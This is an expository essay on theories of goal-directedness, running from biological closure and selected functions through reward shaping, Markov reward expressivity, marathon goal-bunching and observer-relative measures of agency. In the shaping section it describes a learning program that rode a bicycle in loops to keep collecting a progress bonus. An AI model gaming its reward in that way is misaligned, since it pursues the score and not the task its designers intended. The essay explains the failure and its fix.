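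Mossio and Bich argue that a circle of causes is not enough to give a system a goal. In the Earth's water cycle, clouds produce rain, which feeds springs, rivers and lakes, from which water evaporates and forms clouds again. Each part helps to maintain the others, so some authors accept that the cycle has a goal. Mossio and Bich disagree because the water only passes through a chain of transformations, which outside conditions, such as sunlight and the shape of the land, are enough to determine.

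A living system makes many of its own *constraints*. A constraint is a structure that channels a flow of matter or energy and remains intact while it does so. An enzyme is a constraint because it speeds up a reaction without being used up, unlike the sugar that the reaction consumes. Mossio and Bich say that a system has *closure* when its constraints depend on each other for their existence. A very simplified version for the bacterium might look like this.

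| Constraint | What it does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Membrane | Keeps enzymes and nutrients together | Enzymes that make its fats |
| Enzymes | Speed up reactions that release energy and make materials | Ribosomes that assemble them, and the membrane |
| Ribosomes | Assemble proteins | Enzymes that supply their materials and energy |
| Flagella | Drive the cell through water | Ribosomes and enzymes |

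Matter and energy flow from outside through a bacterium's network of constraints, but the network is closed in the sense that its constraints maintain each other. The bacterium's goal is the continued existence of this network, and sugar is a means to that goal.

The flagella, which are spinning filaments, belong to the network only if the other constraints also depend on them, as they do when the cell has to find food. In a well-stirred flask of broth, the cell can live without its flagella, so on a strict reading they have no function there, although they still move the cell.

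Mossio and Bich find closure missing from cybernetics, which treats a goal as the range within which a mechanism keeps some variable, regardless of whether a designer chose that range or the system's existence depends on it. Feedback also requires that the parts it regulates already exist. A thermostat controls a boiler but doesn't produce it, whereas a bacterium produces the proteins it uses to regulate itself.

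Closure may not be unique to organisms. Mossio and Bich concede that symbioses and ecosystems might have it, in which case they would have goals too. They consider closure highly unlikely outside biology, but leave open whether some of the physical structures that persist only while energy flows through them, such as flames and hurricanes, constrain themselves in a simpler way. Bich has since given regulation a larger role in the theory, partly to capture how actively organisms pursue their ends, which brings the theory closer to Di Paolo's.

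### Maintenance and bias

*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) separates *autonomy* from *goal-directedness*. A system is autonomous if it regenerates the constraints that make it up while exchanging matter with its environment. It is goal-directed if its activity is biased towards maintaining its viability, its ability to stay in existence. The paper separates the two because a cell can maintain its constraints without everything it does favouring its survival.

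Suppose a mutation makes the bacterium tumble at the same rate whether or not the sugar concentration is rising. The mutant still rebuilds its membrane and enzymes, so it is still autonomous, but its swimming, unlike the normal bacterium's, is not biased towards keeping it alive.

López-Díaz and Gershenson reserve *agency* for systems that also use some form of anticipation to change how they interact with their environment. A system meets this condition if traces of the past bias what it does next before a threat has fully developed. It doesn't need a separate device for making predictions, so the normal bacterium, which responds to past concentrations, may qualify.

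López-Díaz and Gershenson also add time to the idea of closure by assigning a characteristic time to each process in a diagram of which part makes which. Suppose an enzyme works for two hours. If the cell needs half an hour to make a replacement, the network can keep going. If starvation slows production so that a replacement takes three hours, the enzyme will fail before the next one is ready, although a diagram without times would look the same in both cases.

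This makes precariousness measurable, at least in principle, and allows for partial cases. A virus outside its host cannot regenerate the constraints it needs, so it is not autonomous, but it can take part in agent-like processes once inside a cell. López-Díaz and Gershenson would also accept a non-living synthetic system as an agent if it met their conditions. They do less to support the step from existence to norms, because defining goals in terms of viability already treats continued existence as the standard.

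### Goals from past selection

A rival tradition explains biological purposes by what happened to an organism's ancestors. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of a thing is an effect that explains why the thing is there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because they make a thumping sound. In Ruth Millikan's related theory of 1984, a trait's function depends on which effects of its earlier copies helped it to keep being copied. In biology, such explanations usually appeal to natural selection.

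On this view, the bacterium's way of tumbling is for reaching food, because ancestors that tumbled this way found more food and left more descendants. If it swims towards a compound it can't digest, it has gone wrong, since reaching such compounds did not help its ancestors. The flagella are for swimming even in a flask where the cell doesn't need to swim. The theory also covers defects. A heart that cannot pump is still for pumping, because that is what earlier hearts did.

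Selection does not explain the goals of something without a history. The first living cells had no ancestors, so nothing in them had a selected function, yet they must have been able to keep themselves going. Mossio and Bich similarly argue that selection presupposes organisms that can already survive and reproduce. They also object that a theory about the past cannot capture what a trait does for its bearer now. Someone who agrees with Wright or Millikan could reply that being useful is different from having a function, and that biologists need both ideas.

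Wright and Millikan explain what functions traits have, but it doesn't follow that anything has the goal of using them that way. Mossio and Bich suggest that in a selection theory, goals would belong to the lineage, the series of ancestors and descendants, though they admit that people don't usually speak of lineages as having goals.

### Salmon that die after spawning

The two theories give the same answer for most traits, since staying alive usually helps an organism to leave descendants, but they give different answers for Pacific salmon. All five species, including Chinook and sockeye, return to their home rivers, spawn once and die (Bay Nature, 2013). Steve Lindley, a fisheries scientist interviewed in the article, explains that every organism has to balance the energy it spends on surviving to breed once against the energy it spends on surviving to breed again. Salmon are an extreme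 case because they put all their energy into breeding once.

In some salmon species, sexual maturity triggers the damage that kills the fish. Experimenters have greatly lengthened the lives of these salmon by preventing them from maturing.

Selection explains why salmon die after spawning. Salmon that put all their energy into one spawning left more descendants than salmon that kept some in reserve. Their behaviour is for producing offspring, and their death is a side effect. But if a salmon's most basic goal is to continue existing, then maturing works directly against that goal, and a fish that never matures is more successful than one that spawns.

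Many other organisms raise the same problem as salmon, though less dramatically. Artiga and Martínez object that some traits do nothing important for an organism's self-maintenance. Sperm is a standard example, since it fertilises eggs but does not help keep the male alive.

Mossio and his colleagues reply that what maintains itself is an organisation, which need not end when one organism dies. The young salmon continue the same organisation, so spawning helps to maintain it just as a heartbeat does. This reply works well for a bacterium, which divides into two cells that both inherit working membranes and enzymes, but less well for salmon. Closure was supposed to require dependence in both directions, and the young salmon hatch after their mother has died, so they can do nothing to maintain her.

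One can restore the mutual dependence by considering kinds of things instead of individuals, since there would be no adult salmon without eggs and no eggs without adult salmon. Artiga and Martínez think that extending the theory across generations turns it into another theory about the past. Mossio and his colleagues deny this, because closure describes how the parts depend on each other, not the order in which they appeared. Starvation is plausibly bad for a bacterium because the bacterium itself would cease to exist. But even if Mossio and his colleagues are right, it is harder to say for whom spawning is good if the system that survives is an organisation shared by parents and offspring.

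Another reply gives up the idea of a single basic goal. The philosopher Craig Delancey proposed two kinds of function, one for self-maintenance and one for reproduction. *Rethinking Biological Functions* describes a related theory by Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini (2017), which lists survival, development and reproduction as separate biological goals. Treating reproduction as separate from survival fits the salmon well, but precariousness then no longer explains every goal. An individual salmon can exist without reproducing, so the need to reproduce must come from something else, such as the population's need for new members.

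Jonas's question about what continues suggests another answer. Perhaps a salmon maintains its identity as a salmon, and that identity includes spawning. The fish that never matures would then live longer but fail to complete a salmon's life. But we can't know that spawning is part of a salmon's identity unless we already know what salmon are supposed to do, which the argument from precariousness was meant to explain.

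The salmon does maintain itself for most of its life. On the way upriver, its body regulates its blood chemistry, and it avoids predators when it can. But these activities seem to be means of reaching the spawning ground, whereas in the argument from precariousness, survival is the final goal and everything else is a means to it.

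## Whether a goal is a state, a ranking or a change

One can describe a salmon's goal as a state (being at the spawning ground), a ranking (more offspring over fewer) or a change (being further upriver than yesterday). The definitions so far differ on which form is right. The firm in Bosnia is a better test case than the salmon because its goal includes numbers.

### One target in three forms

If the firm's goal is a state, it is a market share of at least 8.5 percent in December. If it is a ranking, it is a preference for higher December shares over lower ones. If it is a change, it is a rise of at least 1.5 percentage points between January and December. Four firms with different histories show where these three versions of the goal differ.

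| Firm | January | December | State: at least 8.5 | Ranking: more is better | Change: up at least 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 8.5 | met | joint second | met |
| B | 10 | 8.5 | met | joint second | missed |
| C | 5 | 6.5 | missed | last | met |
| D | 9 | 9.5 | met | first | missed |

A goal defined as a state ignores where a firm started, so Firm B meets it by shrinking. A ranking places Firm D above Firm A but doesn't show whether either has done enough. A goal defined as a change ignores the level a firm reaches. Firm C has grown as much as Firm A, but its 6.5 percent isn't enough to pay for a warehouse that needs 8.5 percent.

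The state and the change can be different goals even when both set the same target in January. If the firm certainly started at 7 percent, the same December results satisfy both. But suppose an auditor finds in May that the January share was really 7.4 percent. The state still requires 8.5 percent, while the change now requires 8.9. Directors who had promised their shareholders 1.5 points of growth would have to raise their target, while directors who wanted to pay for the warehouse would keep theirs.

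A ranking can reproduce either of them if it ranks pairs of starting and final shares. For example, it could put every firm that rose by 1.5 points above every firm that didn't. But it would then be a ranking of histories, which takes much more to specify than a ranking of outcomes.

### When improvement reduces to an end state

Often histories are unnecessary, because a series of improvements adds up to a value for the last state. Let x₀ be the firm's share in January and x₁, x₂ and so on its share at later dates, up to x_T in December. Score each step by the rise in the share. The total is

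(x₁ − x₀) + (x₂ − x₁) + … + (x_T − x_{T−1}) = x_T − x₀.

When the improvements are added up, the intermediate shares cancel, leaving the December share minus x₀. The directors can't change x₀, so whatever gives the largest total improvement also gives the largest December share. This holds under uncertainty too, because the expected total is the expected December share minus a constant. The intermediate terms also cancel if the directors score each step by the rise in some utility V(x), leaving a total of V(x_T) − V(x₀).

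Conversely, if the total score never depends on the route, the score for each change must be a difference between the values of two states. Let f(a, b) be the score for moving from share a to share b, and fix a share c. Going from c to b by way of a must score the same as going there directly, so f(c, a) + f(a, b) = f(c, b). If we define V(x) as f(c, x), then f(a, b) = V(b) − V(a).

This is a difficulty for the view that a direction of change is a more basic kind of goal than a state. If the route doesn't matter and the end date is fixed, wanting "more than now" is just a preference about where to end up. A change is a separate kind of goal only when the terms of the sum don't cancel. The table shows two ways this can happen. In the last column, the second step has only 0.9 times the weight of the first.

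| Route | Plain sum | Losses counted double | Second step discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 → 8.5 → 8.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 7 → 6 → 8.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 7 → 9 → 8.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.55 |

Discounting rewards the firm for rising early and falling late, so even a round trip can have a positive score. Going from 7 to 9 and back to 7 scores 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2, and a firm that repeated the trip forever would keep adding to its score while always returning to 7.

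Programmers had a similar problem when they gave learning programs extra rewards for progress, a practice called *shaping*. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm described a program that was learning to ride a bicycle to a destination. It got a bonus for progress and learned to ride in a loop, collecting the bonus repeatedly.

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell traced well-known failures of this kind to bonuses that were not differences in a potential, a number Φ(s) attached to each state s. They used a *Markov decision process*, in which an agent's action in the present state earns a reward and determines the probabilities of the next state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, the safe bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

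With Φ equal to market share and γ = 0.9, the round trip through 9 percent now earns a bonus of 1.1 − 0.9 × 2.7 = −1.33. Staying at 7 percent for two steps earns the same bonus, −0.7 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −1.33, so the trip no longer has an advantage over staying. Ng and colleagues proved that adding such a bonus never changes which policy is best, and that any other kind of addition may change it unless one assumes more about the process.

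The result has a consequence for goals. With the discount built in, the bonuses cancel as before and add up to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the process never ends and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero, so every policy earns the same total, −Φ(s₀). A bonus of this kind can help an agent learn to pursue a goal that some other reward supplies. On its own, over an endless future, it supplies no goal at all. (Some theorists of animal learning define reward as a fall in the body's deviation from its proper state, so they too have to decide how to discount.)

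Revising the goal midway also stops the sum from cancelling. Suppose the firm scores itself by how far it narrows the gap to its target. The target is 8.5 percent until June, when the directors lower it to 7.5 percent to restore their margins. A firm that climbs from 7 to 8.5 by June and drops to 7.5 by December scores 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. One that stays at 7 until June and then rises to 7.5 scores only 0.5, although both start at 7 and finish at 7.5.

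One can repair the sum by also counting how much the gap changes when the target is revised. Both firms then score 1.5. But a firm can also score 1.5 by staying at 7 percent all year and lowering its target to 7, without selling anything more.

When losses count double, the dip to 6 percent lowers the total only because the firm measures each loss from its previous result, so the point of comparison moves. Suppose the firm instead measures every result from a fixed 8.5 percent and counts shortfalls double. Then 6 percent is always worth −5, 7 percent is worth −3 and 8.5 percent is worth 0. The steps from 7 to 6 to 8.5 add up to −2 + 5 = 3, the same as for the direct rise, so the route doesn't matter even though losses still count double.

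### What rewards on single steps cannot express

Many researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies agents learning from rewards, accept the reward hypothesis. It holds that pursuing any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested a version in which the reward is *Markov*, meaning it depends on the present step and not on how the agent got there.

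Abel and colleagues imagine Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. Alice's task can be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies or a partial ranking of the paths Bob might take. For each of these three kinds of task, they proved that some tasks in some environments have no Markov reward that expresses them.

One of their examples also applies to the firm. Suppose the directors run one campaign in spring and one in autumn, and want one to be a price cut and the other to be advertising, in either order. Let the rewards for a price cut be p₁ in spring and p₂ in autumn, and those for advertising a₁ and a₂. The two acceptable plans earn p₁ + a₂ and a₁ + p₂, and the two unacceptable plans earn p₁ + p₂ and a₁ + a₂. Each pair adds up to p₁ + p₂ + a₁ + a₂, so no choice of rewards makes both acceptable plans earn more than both unacceptable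 ones.

A robot on a grid has the same trouble with the task "always move in the same direction" if its state is only its position, because the position doesn't record which way it was going.

Some failures occur only because the requirement is too strict. If the directors want at least one price cut, no reward makes all three acceptable plans exactly equal and also better than two rounds of advertising. But a reward of 1 for each price cut makes all three better than two rounds of advertising, which is presumably good enough. Abel and colleagues call this looser standard *range* realisation. The mixed-campaign task still fails, because the totals are equal under either standard.

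Besides these examples, which may look contrived, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. They used an efficient algorithm to check whether a suitable reward existed for each set. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. People are unlikely to want a random set of policies, though, so the experiment is weak evidence about how often real goals would lack a suitable reward.

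"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" proves that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even if no single reward expresses it in all of them. This supports the paper's suggestion that a reward is a way of conveying a task, not the task itself, since a person's goal can stay the same while the reward needed to convey it changes with the environment.

A utility function over whole histories removes most of the difficulty. The directors can give 1 to each mixed history and 0 to the other two. Histories can also record whether a firm rose or fell to 8.5 percent, and whether it dipped to 6 on the way. Often a small part of the history is enough. If the autumn state includes what the firm did in spring, a reward on single steps can express the mixed-campaign task. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that a simple procedure for building richer states resolves one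 of the counterexamples in the same way.

The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. If the firm's share can take ten values and the directors look at it every month, a year has a trillion possible histories. Abel and colleagues give this kind of growth as one reason for setting history-based rewards aside. Another problem is that any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories, such as one that assigns 1 to the history that actually happened and 0 to every other. The existence of such a function is therefore no evidence that a firm had a goal.

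Some goals can't be expressed even as preferences over histories. Abel and colleagues' other counterexample is a preference between two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Both produce the same histories with the same probabilities, so any utility function over histories gives them the same expected utility. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express three further kinds of task: those with several objectives, those sensitive to risk, and *modal* tasks, which concern what an agent could do. A firm that wants to remain able to leave Bosnia, whether or not it ever does, has a modal goal. Two firms with identical sales records can differ in whether they are able to leave.

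### Goals as reference points

Psychologists have proposed an account that uses parts of all three forms. In *Goals as reference points*, Heath, Larrick and Wu (1999) argue that people judge results as gains or losses relative to their goals, in the way prospect theory describes. In that theory, developed by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, a gain of x has the value x^α and a loss of x has the value −λx^α. They estimated α at 0.88 and λ at 2.25 from choices between gambles.

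If the goal is 8.5 percent, a December share of 9 percent has a value of about 0.54 and a share of 8 percent has a value of about −1.22. Missing the goal by half a point therefore hurts more than twice as much as beating it by half a point pleases, which is called *loss aversion*. A change of a given size also matters less the farther the share is from the goal, which psychologists call *diminishing sensitivity*. Going from 7 to 7.1 percent adds about 0.19, while going from 8.4 to 8.5 percent adds about 0.30, so the directors can be expected to try hardest when they have almost reached the goal.

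On this account, all market shares are still ranked, but one is the reference point, and the value of the others depends on their distance from it. This is less crude than a threshold. Because the reference point is fixed, the goal still amounts to a value for each final state.

Subgoals can make the route to a goal matter again. *Savings subgoals and reference points* gives the example of replacing a goal of 3,000 dollars for a used car with one of 60 dollars a week. A saver who puts away nothing one week and 120 dollars the next is on schedule for the car. But if she judges each week separately and counts losses double, the first week counts as a loss of 120 and the second as a gain of 60.

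Higgins, Kanze and colleagues (2018), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, doubt that losses generally weigh more than gains. Their review includes cases where gains weigh more, and they suggest that people may use several reference points at once. If they are right, a goal could still be a reference point, but we couldn't assume that missing it always hurts more than exceeding it pleases.

### Marathon runners

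The best-known field evidence comes from *Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Allen, Dechow and colleagues, 2014), a working paper on 9,524,071 marathon finishing times, mostly from the United States and after 2000. (The 2017 journal version has 9,789,093.) Finishing times should form a smooth curve if runners simply prefer faster times and effort gets steadily harder, but they should pile up just below round numbers if many runners have those numbers as goals.

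A survey that Allen and colleagues cite gave good reason to expect such goals. In it, 86.3 percent of marathon runners had a time goal, and about half of those goals were multiples of 30 minutes. Only about a quarter of the runners with a goal beat it, so these goals were not forecasts.

Finishing times cluster just before round numbers. 92,970 runners finished in the minute just before four hours, compared with 71,682 in the minute just after. The minute before three hours had 51.4 percent more finishers than the minute after, and there were smaller excesses at many of the ten-minute marks.

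Planning explains part of this, since some bunching on a three-hour pace is already visible at 10 kilometres. Late effort also contributes. About 35 percent of runners who are right on course for a round number speed up over the last 2.195 kilometres, compared with about 25 percent of runners overall.

Allen and colleagues checked several other explanations for the bunching. Some round times qualify runners for the Boston Marathon, but three hours had not been a qualifying time since 1989. Official pacemakers can't explain much either, because the bunching also appears in races with fewer than 200 finishers. Runners in big races often cross the starting line minutes after the official start. Among those who started at least two minutes late, the excess of finishers just before four hours was 12.6 percent by their own elapsed time and 1 percent by the official clock.

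Runners also seem to change goals during a race. The 2007 Chicago Marathon took place in extreme heat, and only 3.2 percent of surveyed runners met their original goals, yet the distribution of finishing times still jumped at 4:00, 4:30 and 5:00. This is an example of the revised target discussed earlier in this section, so one can't judge such a runner's whole race by a single fixed scale.

Beating a previous time is a goal about change. In a small check for this goal, Allen and colleagues matched runners by name and age to see whether unusually many finished just under their own time from the previous running of the same marathon. They found very limited evidence of this, and they suspect that previous times matter more in shorter races, which people run more often.

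Finishing times don't show what any individual runner wanted. They also don't show the shape of the value function, because a sudden jump in satisfaction at four hours produces much the same bunching as loss aversion. A separate study of runners' satisfaction found evidence of both. In the model that best fits the times around four hours, only 6 percent of runners have a reference point, although different assumptions could give a similar curve with a higher percentage.

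The data also don't show whether round-number goals make people faster overall. Some runners hurry to get under four hours, while others comfortably ahead of that time appear to ease off. Many may mainly want to tell their friends that they ran a marathon in under four hours. Allen and colleagues reply that this would still be a judgement relative to a reference point. That is fair, but the reference point might then be the friends' rather than the runners'.

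### Goals to reach and goals to keep up

Some goals, such as finishing a marathon, can be completed, while others, such as keeping a warehouse solvent, require continued upkeep. Computer scientists who specify tasks for software agents write "eventually p" for a condition the agent should bring about and "always p" for one it should maintain. *Intention progression with temporally extended goals* distinguishes *state goals*, which one can check at a single moment, from *temporally extended goals*, which one can check only over a stretch of time. Zhao (2010) similarly allows a goal to restrict the path as well as specify the states to reach.

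The firm can never definitively miss the goal "eventually reach 8.5 percent", because it could still reach it later. It can miss "always stay above 7 percent" in any month, but however long it succeeds, it never finishes meeting that goal. If a system must be able to miss its goal, then a goal of reaching some state needs a deadline, which here is December.

The formula "always p" is also too strict for much ordinary upkeep. By that standard, the office thermostat would have failed at eight in the morning, when the room was at 17 degrees. *Maintenance of social commitments in multiagent systems* (2021) makes this objection and allows a condition to lapse and come back. A better formula for the thermostat is "whenever the room is out of range, eventually bring it back", preferably with a time limit.

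Scoring improvements works badly when the goal is to maintain a state. A firm that holds 8.5 percent all year earns zero at every step, however much work that took. If firms instead earn one point for each month at 8.5 percent or above, it gets 12 points. A firm that fell to 5 percent in February and recovered in December would get 2, for January and December, although neither firm had a net improvement over the year.

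People also seem to think about maintenance differently. *Maintenance versus Attainment Goals* (Stamatogiannakis, Chattopadhyay and Chakravarti, 2010) reports several experiments in which participants judged it harder to keep something at its present level than to improve it slightly. After solving a word puzzle, for example, they thought it would be harder to solve the next one in at most the same time than to do it a second faster. This is a mistake, because anyone who finishes a second faster has also finished in at most the same time. Participants thinking about maintenance came up with more reasons for failure and fewer for success, and the difference disappeared when a cue made success and failure equally salient.

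In Luhmann's temporal account, a goal is a difference between present and future with a preferred direction. This easily covers goals of reaching a new state. It can also cover maintaining a state by correcting lapses, as a series of small goals. For example, each time the firm's share falls below 8.5 percent, the firm tries to bring it back up, and each attempt has its own goal.

The temporal account covers upkeep that prevents lapses only if the gap can also be between two possible futures, as when the firm defends its 8.5 percent share against a new competitor. The account should probably allow this. Otherwise, a firm would acquire a goal each time it let its share slip, but would have no goal if it never let that happen.

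## Whether goals belong to the system or to its observer

Any behaviour fits some utility function over histories, so finding one that fits what the firm in Bosnia did doesn't show that the firm had a goal. An observer may have derived the function from the firm's behaviour.

### A utility function for any behaviour

The construction is short. Let π be the rule a system follows, so that π(h) is the action it takes after the history h. Give a complete history, with actions a₁, a₂, … and observations o₁, o₂, …, the utility

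U = 1 if a_t = π(a₁, o₁, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1}) at every step t, and U = 0 otherwise.

A utility function U can assign 1 to every history in which a system follows its policy π, and less to every other history. A system that always follows π then gets the maximum utility of 1 whatever its surroundings do, while one that sometimes departs from π gets less on average. For example, if a clerk in Sarajevo raises prices on odd-numbered dates and lowers them on even-numbered ones, this is the only optimal way to set prices under his U. For a system that acts at random, one can give every history the same utility, which makes every behaviour optimal.

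In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah used this result against a common argument about advanced AI. The argument starts with the fact that others can exploit an agent with incoherent preferences. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each swap and end up where it started, with less money. According to the argument, a capable system would avoid being exploited, so by the representation theorem it would act as if it maximised expected utility, and would therefore pursue goals.

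Shah rejected the last step. His counterexamples included a robot that only twitches, an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent whose response to each history was picked at random beforehand. Each maximises a utility function over histories, and there is no particular way to exploit any of them. The twitching robot may lose all its money, but that does not lower its utility.

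Coherence restricts behaviour only if one also assumes that utility depends on particular things, such as money or the state of the world. That assumption may be reasonable for a system that people built to get results, but then one expects the system to have goals because of how people built it.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out that any measure of goal-directedness has to exclude utility functions that merely fit one system's behaviour. They mention that a measure can do this by penalising complicated utility functions or by letting utility depend only on things other than the system's own actions.

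### Three observer-relative positions

For Luhmann, ends and means are one of the distinctions an observer can draw, and an observer who doesn't use it will find no ends. Luhmann also distinguished between attributing an event to a system, which makes it the system's action, and attributing it to the environment, which makes it something the system experienced. If a firm's market share rises, a journalist may credit the firm's campaign and see the rise as its achievement, while a competitor may credit the weak currency and see no achievement.

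The observer can also be the firm itself. When the board records that "we are aiming for 8.5 percent", the firm is describing itself. Luhmann would treat this description as another of the firm's operations. Like any description, it simplifies, and an auditor could observe it in turn. Unlike the journalist's description, the firm uses it as a premise for later decisions, such as setting sales quotas. A goal can therefore depend on an observer and still affect what the system does. A thermostat doesn't describe itself, so on this view someone else has to ascribe a goal to it.

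The neuroscientist Inés Samengo reaches a similar position from physics. In *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017), she argues that goal-directed behaviour takes many possible initial states to a few final ones. This lowers the system's entropy, which roughly measures how many states it might be in. Conversely, she holds that one can ascribe a goal to any system whose entropy falls. But the basic laws of physics are reversible, so a complete description of the world never loses information about where things started. Entropy can fall only in a part of the world that someone has marked off.

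Her example is a gas in two connected chambers. A demon operates a sliding door and lets molecules pass only from right to left. If there are 100 molecules, recording which chamber each one is in takes 100 bits at first. When all the molecules are on the left it takes none, but the demon's memory now holds 100 bits about where they were. An observer who leaves out the demon can accurately say that the gas "wants" to shrink. For an observer who includes the demon and its memory, the entropy has stayed the same and there is no goal.

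Samengo thinks brains evolved to pick out such systems because doing so makes them easier to predict. It is easier to suppose that a dog wants to bury its bone than to keep track of its neurons. But if the demon operates only on weekdays, "the gas wants to shrink" predicts badly on weekends, and the observer needs a better model.

This makes goals very common. A marble that settles at the bottom of a bowl also goes from many possible positions to one, and Samengo accepts that even a trivial local fall in entropy is enough for an observer to ascribe agency. She also counts observing goals as goal-directed behaviour, so the observer needs an observer too, which starts a regress. She suggests that a brain might observe itself, but admits that she can't give a complete account. Her argument shows that the observer chooses the boundary, but not that the observer chooses what happens inside it,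 since the gas moves to the left whether or not anyone is interested in it.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett put more weight on prediction. Taking the *intentional stance* means treating a thing "as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires, and working out what it would do. If this predicts better than the alternatives, the thing really has those beliefs and desires, in the only sense Dennett thought mattered. He imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker from physics alone. They would still miss something real, which is that the stockbroker could have placed the same order through many different movements, on the phone or on paper.

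Dennett's standard rules out the clerk's utility function, because nobody could write it down without already knowing what the clerk does on every date. The standard doesn't guarantee a unique answer, however. Dennett accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same behaviour, both useful, with no further fact to decide between them.

### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. An observer sees a series of actions and considers two explanations. A *device* follows a rule that connects inputs with outputs, while an *agent* does whatever best serves some goal, with occasional mistakes. Let M_d be the average probability of the observed actions over all the devices considered, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand, and let M_g be the same for agents. If both explanations start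 out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

In the most general version, each device or goal has a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length in bits of its shortest description. A utility function that lists everything the system did has a very long description, so it gets almost no weight.

A simpler version of the test used a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's possible goals were the balloons, while a device could react only to its last move and whatever was in front of it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the negative logarithm of the probability was 18.16 for devices and 11.31 for agents. That difference of 6.85 means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough,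 but it counted as a device when it ran in circles.

Whether a system counts as an agent or a device depends on which explanations the observer allows. One triangle headed for a magenta balloon and then turned towards a green one. Explaining it as a device scored 64.5 (lower is better), and explaining it as an agent with a single fixed goal scored 92.1, so it counted as a device. When the observer allowed agents to change goals on the way, the agent explanation's score fell to 30.3, and the same triangle counted as an agent. Similarly, a triangle that followed the walls counted as a device, but the list of possible goals did not include "avoid walls".

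Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the resulting probability subjective. Following Dennett, they treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally short. The network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo is a much clearer case for the intentional stance. It only reacts to the board, but describing its reactions takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" takes four words.

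### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) criticises tests that consider only what a system actually does. It gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock's position is optimal for stopping the water, but the rock would not move if the pipe were wider. The paper also objects that a system with very few possible behaviours, such as a single yes or no, already has such a short description that attributing a goal to it could not shorten the description.

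"Discovering Agents" defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm counts as an agent if it would set a different price after learning that its customers had become more sensitive to price. To apply the definition, an experimenter changes how one variable affects another, gives the system a chance to learn about the change, and checks whether its policy changes too.

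Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and 0.3 if it chooses left.

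| Change | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Cheese is on the right with probability 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Mouse ends up where it intended with probability 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A mouse that wants cheese and knows about either change will start choosing left. A further experiment separates final from instrumental goals. If the experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese, the ice should stop affecting its choice, which would show that its position was only a means. But the mouse's response to where the cheese is doesn't depend on any further effect of the cheese, at least in this small model, so the cheese is the final goal.

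Kenton and colleagues also apply the test to a thermostat. Suppose someone replaces the office boiler with a machine that cools the room. At 18 degrees the thermostat switches it on, the room gets colder, and the machine stays on. The thermostat's rule hasn't changed, so the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the machine, they would presumably have wired it the other way round, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

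This result agrees with the earlier suggestion that the goal program belongs to whoever chose the thermostat's two rules. It also separates the ability to correct for a disturbance from the ability to change the rule for correcting it, which feedback theories tend to treat together. The thermostat can make up for an open window by running the boiler for longer, but it can't cope with a boiler that cools the room. Ashby's homeostat probably could, because it changed its own connections. A bacterium that swims towards a harmful sugar substitute may be unable to change its rule for tumbling, although natural selection could change the rule over many generations.

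The observer still decides whether to count the designers as part of the system. Chin and colleagues call whatever sets goals an *entity* and whatever it uses to achieve them a *system*, and allow the two to overlap to any degree. Kenton and colleagues say that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. That seems right, but it means that people who disagree about whether a thermostat has a goal may agree on every prediction and differ only about what to call it.

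### Scoring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott and colleagues propose measuring how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random. A thermostat scores fairly well on this measure, since one can predict fairly well when it will start the boiler by assuming that its goal is to keep the room between 18 and 22 degrees.

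For each level of expected utility that a system could reach, they take the policy that reaches it while being otherwise as random as possible. This gives a range of hypothetical agents, from hopeless to perfect, that assumes as little as possible about them. For a utility function U and a system that follows the policy π, the score is

MEG_U(π) = max E_π[Σ (log π′(D) − log(1/n_D))],

where the maximum is over these hypothetical policies π′, the sum is over the system's decisions D, and n_D is the number of options in each decision. The probabilities π′(D) can depend on what the system has observed. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.

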